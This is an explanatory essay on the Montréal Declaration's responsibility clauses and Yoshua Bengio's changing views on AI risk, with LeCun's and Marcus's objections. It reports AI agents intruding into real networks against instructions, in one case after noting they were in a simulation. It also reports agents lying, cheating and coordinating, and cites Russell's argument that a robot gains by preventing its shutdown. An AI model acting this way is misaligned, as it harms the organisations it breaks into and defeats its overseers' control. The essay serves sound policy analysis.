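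In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the real-world rate could be quite different. Still, a developer that has seen these figures knows what kind of harm to guard against and would find it much harder to claim surprise if a similar incident occurred.

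Criminal law is harder to apply than clause 9.4, which treats negligence as enough for responsibility. The main US computer crime statute generally requires intent, and even its provision on reckless damage starts from intentional access. No court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. Cohen and colleagues think that a company could be reckless if it deliberately disabled safeguards while leaving a model connected to outside networks. This fits the OpenAI test, where the company knew of the restricted link, better than the Anthropic tests, where nobody knew of a connection. In Britain, Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in a 1990 law and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real cyber harm.

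### Responsibility inside organisations

Clause 9.4 refers to "people", but the Anthropic incidents involved two companies, a set of instructions, a network configuration and a model. A legal scholar who works on digital government has objected that the Declaration treats responsibility as individual in this way. The text contrasts artificial intelligence with the natural intelligence of individual humans, as though each operated alone. In practice, software, databases, officials and institutions produce a decision together. The scholar would assign each actor specific obligations according to its place in the arrangement.

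This is a strong objection to 9.1 and 9.4, although the Declaration addresses organisations as well as individuals. Spreading responsibility can leave everyone with too little of it, but specific obligations would guard against that. Before a cybersecurity test, for instance, one named party would have to confirm that the network was closed, and another would have to watch the logs.

Organisations that signed the Declaration have understood responsibility in very different ways. Bretel contacted nearly 150 of them and interviewed about ten, including software firms, investment funds and human rights institutes. One wanted the supplier and the user of an AI system to share responsibility. A company whose software could end up in cars or medical robots thought it carried a small part of the responsibility. Another held that designers should answer for every consequence of their algorithms,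 yet its engineers delegated responsibility to the ethicist who supervised the project. With so few interviews, the study cannot show how common any of these views is. Dilhac, the Declaration's lead drafter, co-supervised the study.

The signatories gave responsibility more attention than any other principle, but often treated it as a synonym for ethics. Bretel concluded that the Declaration's concepts did not need updating, but recommended defining responsibility more precisely, partly to clarify who is covered when damage occurs. The Declaration's glossary defines reliability, training and "filter bubble", but has no entry for responsibility.

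## How did Yoshua Bengio's concerns change after the Declaration?

Yoshua Bengio marked the signing of the Declaration in December 2018 with an essay for The Conversation. He wrote that lethal autonomous weapons had concerned him from the start, because machines do not understand the moral context of killing and because such weapons could destabilise the world order. He also worried about job losses, discrimination and the abuse of personal data. He described how a biased system can reinforce its own bias. If software sends more police officers to a neighbourhood, they report more crimes there, and the new figures make the neighbourhood look more dangerous. He proposed political remedies, such as rules that force businesses to use fairer algorithms and a guaranteed income for people in a changing job market.

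The essay does not mention AI systems escaping human control. It was a short article for the public, so the omission proves little by itself. But Bengio had discussed that risk before and did so again the following year.

### Before ChatGPT

In Knight's (2016) interview *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Bengio rejected the idea that AI might start improving itself and become difficult to control. He said that machines learned slowly and only in specialised areas. He was more worried about misuse, such as military uses and manipulative advertising, than about "computers taking over the world".

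A year later he attended the conference that produced the 23 Asilomar principles for beneficial AI. He told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that he had not thought about AI safety as much before the conference. He signed the principles but had a reservation about the principle that people should be "assured" that the goals of highly autonomous systems match human values. He thought perfect agreement might be impossible and would have preferred wording like "we'll do our best".

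The fullest record of Bengio's views from this period is a 2019 debate. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, was then Facebook's chief AI scientist. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve and so has no instinct to survive or dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a robot could become dangerous without a survival instinct. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee is more likely to succeed if it can prevent people from switching it off.

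*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* shows Bengio acting as a moderator. He wrote that it was "not clear" that people could handle machines with the wrong goals, but that it seemed reasonable to expect a solution in the future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not. The remaining 0.1% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, because a 0.1% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8 million lives.

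When he was working on AI ethics in the late 2010s, Bengio already knew the main argument that humans could lose control of AI. He treated loss of control as a research problem for later and misuse as the more pressing danger.

### The revised timeline of 2023

Bengio first looked for ChatGPT's failures, as he recalled in August 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Within a month or two he was more impressed, and GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but now expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

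That June, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he had broken the danger down into four events and invited readers to estimate the probability of each:

- A: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, somebody deliberately gives such a system a catastrophic goal.
- C: given A, somebody instructs such a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
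- D: existing defences prevent a catastrophe anyway.

The overall risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The bracketed part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. If A has a probability of 50%, B and C 10% each, and D 80%, the risk is 0.5 × 0.19 × 0.2, or 1.9%. If C were impossible, it would be 1%. With these invented numbers, someone who considered only deliberate misuse would overlook almost half of the risk. Clause 8.2 of the Declaration, on restricting access to dangerous algorithms, mentions only misuse.

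In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), presented to the US Senate on 25 July, Bengio said he had previously placed human-level AI between a few decades and a century away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years to a couple of decades. He was uncertain about the most extreme risks, but their size made him "lean towards prudence". He therefore proposed licences for people and companies with access to highly capable systems, limits on access to source code and trained models, and a documented safety analysis before both training and deployment. Most of what he asked for in 2026 was already in these proposals.

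### Bengio's own explanation

In October 2026, Bengio gave a more personal account in an open letter, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026). He wrote that he had long played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the possibility of his life's work doing harm, which he called "motivated reasoning". He had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time. After ChatGPT came out, "the cognitive dissonance became too much".

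This is a recollection, and it differs in places from his earlier accounts. The 2026 letter makes the change sound sudden, but in August 2023 Bengio described a concern that grew gradually over the winter and spring. He also wrote then that for most of his career he had not thought about dual use, and that it "never even crossed my mind" to question whether some code should be kept from the public. Yet he is credited as an author of clause 8.2, which addresses that question, and his 2018 essay said that people can exploit new knowledge for harmful purposes. He may have regarded the clause as a precaution for other people's systems, or he may have forgotten it.

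Bengio gave another version in *'We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima'* (University Affairs, 2024), recalling that in the early days "only a few nuts like me" were urging care. The interviews of 2016 and 2017 fit the 2023 account better. By then he was concerned about misuse, but he was not warning about loss of control.

Outsiders cannot check whether Bengio's reasoning was motivated by what he wanted to believe. He also had an ordinary reason to think the danger was remote, because AI systems were weak in 2016. His forecast may have been an honest mistake, even if it also suited him.

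### From precaution to the Security Council

By July 2024 Bengio's argument no longer depended on a particular timeline. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wrote that nobody knew how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intended, so people who saw no cause for worry needed very strong evidence. He argued that uncertainty and high stakes together lead "to the precautionary principle". If all countries and companies could cooperate perfectly, he wrote, they could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AI.

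Critics compare this argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss decides the choice however tiny its probability. Bengio replied that the probabilities were not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. That is 500,000 times the aviation accident rate that Huw Price used as a rough limit. Bengio acknowledged that a survey measures opinion, but the estimate would have to be too high by an enormous factor for the comparison with Pascal's wager to hold.

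In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal that aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany jointly awarded it CAN$300 million in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Bengio had sketched one possible approach in the 2023 FAQ, a system that answers questions truthfully but has no goals and takes no actions. He was confident that such a system could be superhuman and safe, but admitted that somebody could easily write a program around it that used its answers to pursue a goal. LawZero's work is close to a duty that the drafters dropped from the Declaration after 2017, which was to control the autonomy of computer systems.

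*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September 2026, named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. The first two had worried him for years. He described the third, once a distant possibility, as already beginning, because AI agents had recently acted dangerously "against instructions".

Bengio's open letter followed on 8 October, addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He asked those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, where safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with shipping the next model. He conceded that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack. A serious problem with his advice is that if the most careful people leave, less careful people will make the decisions. Bengio also has an interest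 in the outcome, since LawZero is looking for staff. The advice is more persuasive for someone whose safety work mainly helps a company release models sooner than for someone who can stop a release.

### The Declaration and the proposals of 2026

Bengio has mentioned the Declaration several times since 2023. His Senate testimony lists it among his contributions to norms and regulation, and the FAQ cites it as early work on AI's social impact. But none of these texts compares its clauses with his later proposals, so the comparison below is an interpretation he has not endorsed.

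| | The Declaration in 2018 | Bengio in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks | Strict tests before an AI system reaches the market (8.3) | Proof to independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy |
| Incidents | Public, worldwide sharing of errors and flaws (8.5) | Mandatory reporting of all security incidents |
| Accountability | No blame when a reliable system does damage in its intended use (9.5) | Licences and compulsory liability insurance |
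| Acceptable risk | Restricted access when misuse is dangerous and highly probable (8.2) | "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" |

Bengio extends the Declaration most clearly on incident reporting. Clause 8.5, which calls for flaws to be made public, is not binding and does not define a flaw. Bengio wants a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. His version may be less public, since a company could report an incident to an authority without publishing it. That would be an advantage when publishing a flaw would help attackers.

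Bengio extends the Declaration by calling for safety checks as early as the training stage. This fits its general duty to foresee harm, and clause 8.3 already gives public authorities access to test results. He departs from the Declaration by requiring developers to prove that a system is safe, which they can't do just by passing strict tests. In 2024 he wrote that nobody had a method for proving this about advanced AI, so until somebody finds one, his requirement would in effect ban the most powerful systems. It is also far stricter than the "we'll do our best" he preferred in 2017.

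Insurance is compatible with clause 9.5, because compensation does not require blame. Insurance could also reward caution. If an insurer estimated a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, a fair annual premium would be $10 million, and a developer who cut the chance to 0.1% would save $9 million a year. But no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. For harm on that scale the licence matters more, because it lets a government refuse permission in advance. The Declaration has no equivalent, though its drafters intended it to guide legislation.

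Bengio's position changed most sharply on acceptable risk. The sentence in the 2026 letter allows no risk, which is impossible to follow if taken literally. He told TIME in 2023 that he could not bring the risks to zero and that it was "not clear that anybody can". LawZero could not build advanced AI under a literal zero-risk rule either. The threshold in his 2024 post, "non-trivial risk", is more workable and probably closer to what he means.

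The sentence makes more sense as a claim about who may take the risk. Bengio told the Security Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all", and he objects to a few companies risking everyone's future. On that reading, the sentence is closer to the Declaration's principle of democratic participation than to anything in principle 8.

### LeCun's disagreement

LeCun is the only one of the three Turing Award winners who is not deeply worried. He blamed the summer's incidents on poor oversight and design in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, but the sandboxes that should have contained them were "leaky and horribly designed".

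Bengio had addressed this kind of explanation three weeks earlier, though not in reply to LeCun. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he traced the behaviour to training. Developers train a model to imitate human writing, then reward it by trial and error for completing tasks and pleasing the people who rate it. The model comes to act as if it were pursuing whatever earned rewards, including goals that nobody specified. Staying in operation and gaining control are useful steps towards almost any goal, so a model may pursue those too. Bengio was now making Russell's coffee argument himself, having only moderated the discussion of it in 2019. He expected the behaviour to get worse as models improve, unless companies change how they train them. He added that developers are still accountable for it.

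Each account explains part of what happened. A leaky sandbox explains how Anthropic's models reached real systems, but not why they carried on despite evidence that the systems were real.

LeCun's diagnosis also fits poorly with his 2019 argument that the danger belonged to a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines yet "ridiculously stupid" about safeguards. He now thinks that leading laboratories, which build very capable agents, do not understand basic cybersecurity. He can answer that today's agents are far from superintelligent. Park (박, 2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun told an audience in Seoul on 12 October that an AI takeover was science fiction and that, outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge. The exception for software is large, because the agents used software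 skills to break into other organisations.

In Seoul, LeCun also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that progress will be too gradual for a dominant AI to appear suddenly. Bengio also cites aviation, as a model for licensing. They disagree about whether AI developers can learn from failure as aircraft makers did, by studying each crash and improving the next aircraft. In his Senate testimony, Bengio warned that with superhuman AI "we may only have a few chances" to get its goals right. If progress is as gradual as LeCun expects, small failures will give warning of larger ones, and the incidents of 2026 may be examples. These warnings help only if developers correct the cause before building much stronger systems.

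### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Other critics object to the effect of the warnings. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) writes that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse". He believes that a decade of such talk has mainly enriched the frontier companies, because investors put in billions more each time somebody warns that AI will kill everyone. The machine learning researcher Michael I. Jordan does not mind people discussing superintelligence as science fiction, but he told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "it's very, very harmful" when it becomes the dominant subject.

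Bengio linked the Declaration to his later concerns most directly in his 2023 FAQ, when he replied to the objection that discussing catastrophic risks distracts from AI's present harms. He called the objection "a very important point" and cited the Declaration as evidence that he and others had worked on AI's social effects for years. He argued that people don't have to choose between the two concerns. Nobody ignores future sea level rise because climate change is already causing droughts, he wrote, and audits, testing and public oversight help with both discrimination and catastrophe. He also thought that media attention to extinction had sped up political discussion of AI regulation, and pointed to statements by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak.

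That political gain has proved fragile. The Korea Times reported that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes" in September 2026. The reply also does not address Marcus's point about money, although Bengio shares the underlying concern and named concentration of power as a global threat at the UN. It is hard to tell how much the warnings contributed to investment, because investors could also see how quickly the products were improving.

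The reply is more convincing about law than about attention. One licensing system could require tests for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, but a regulator with few staff would still have to decide which to examine first.
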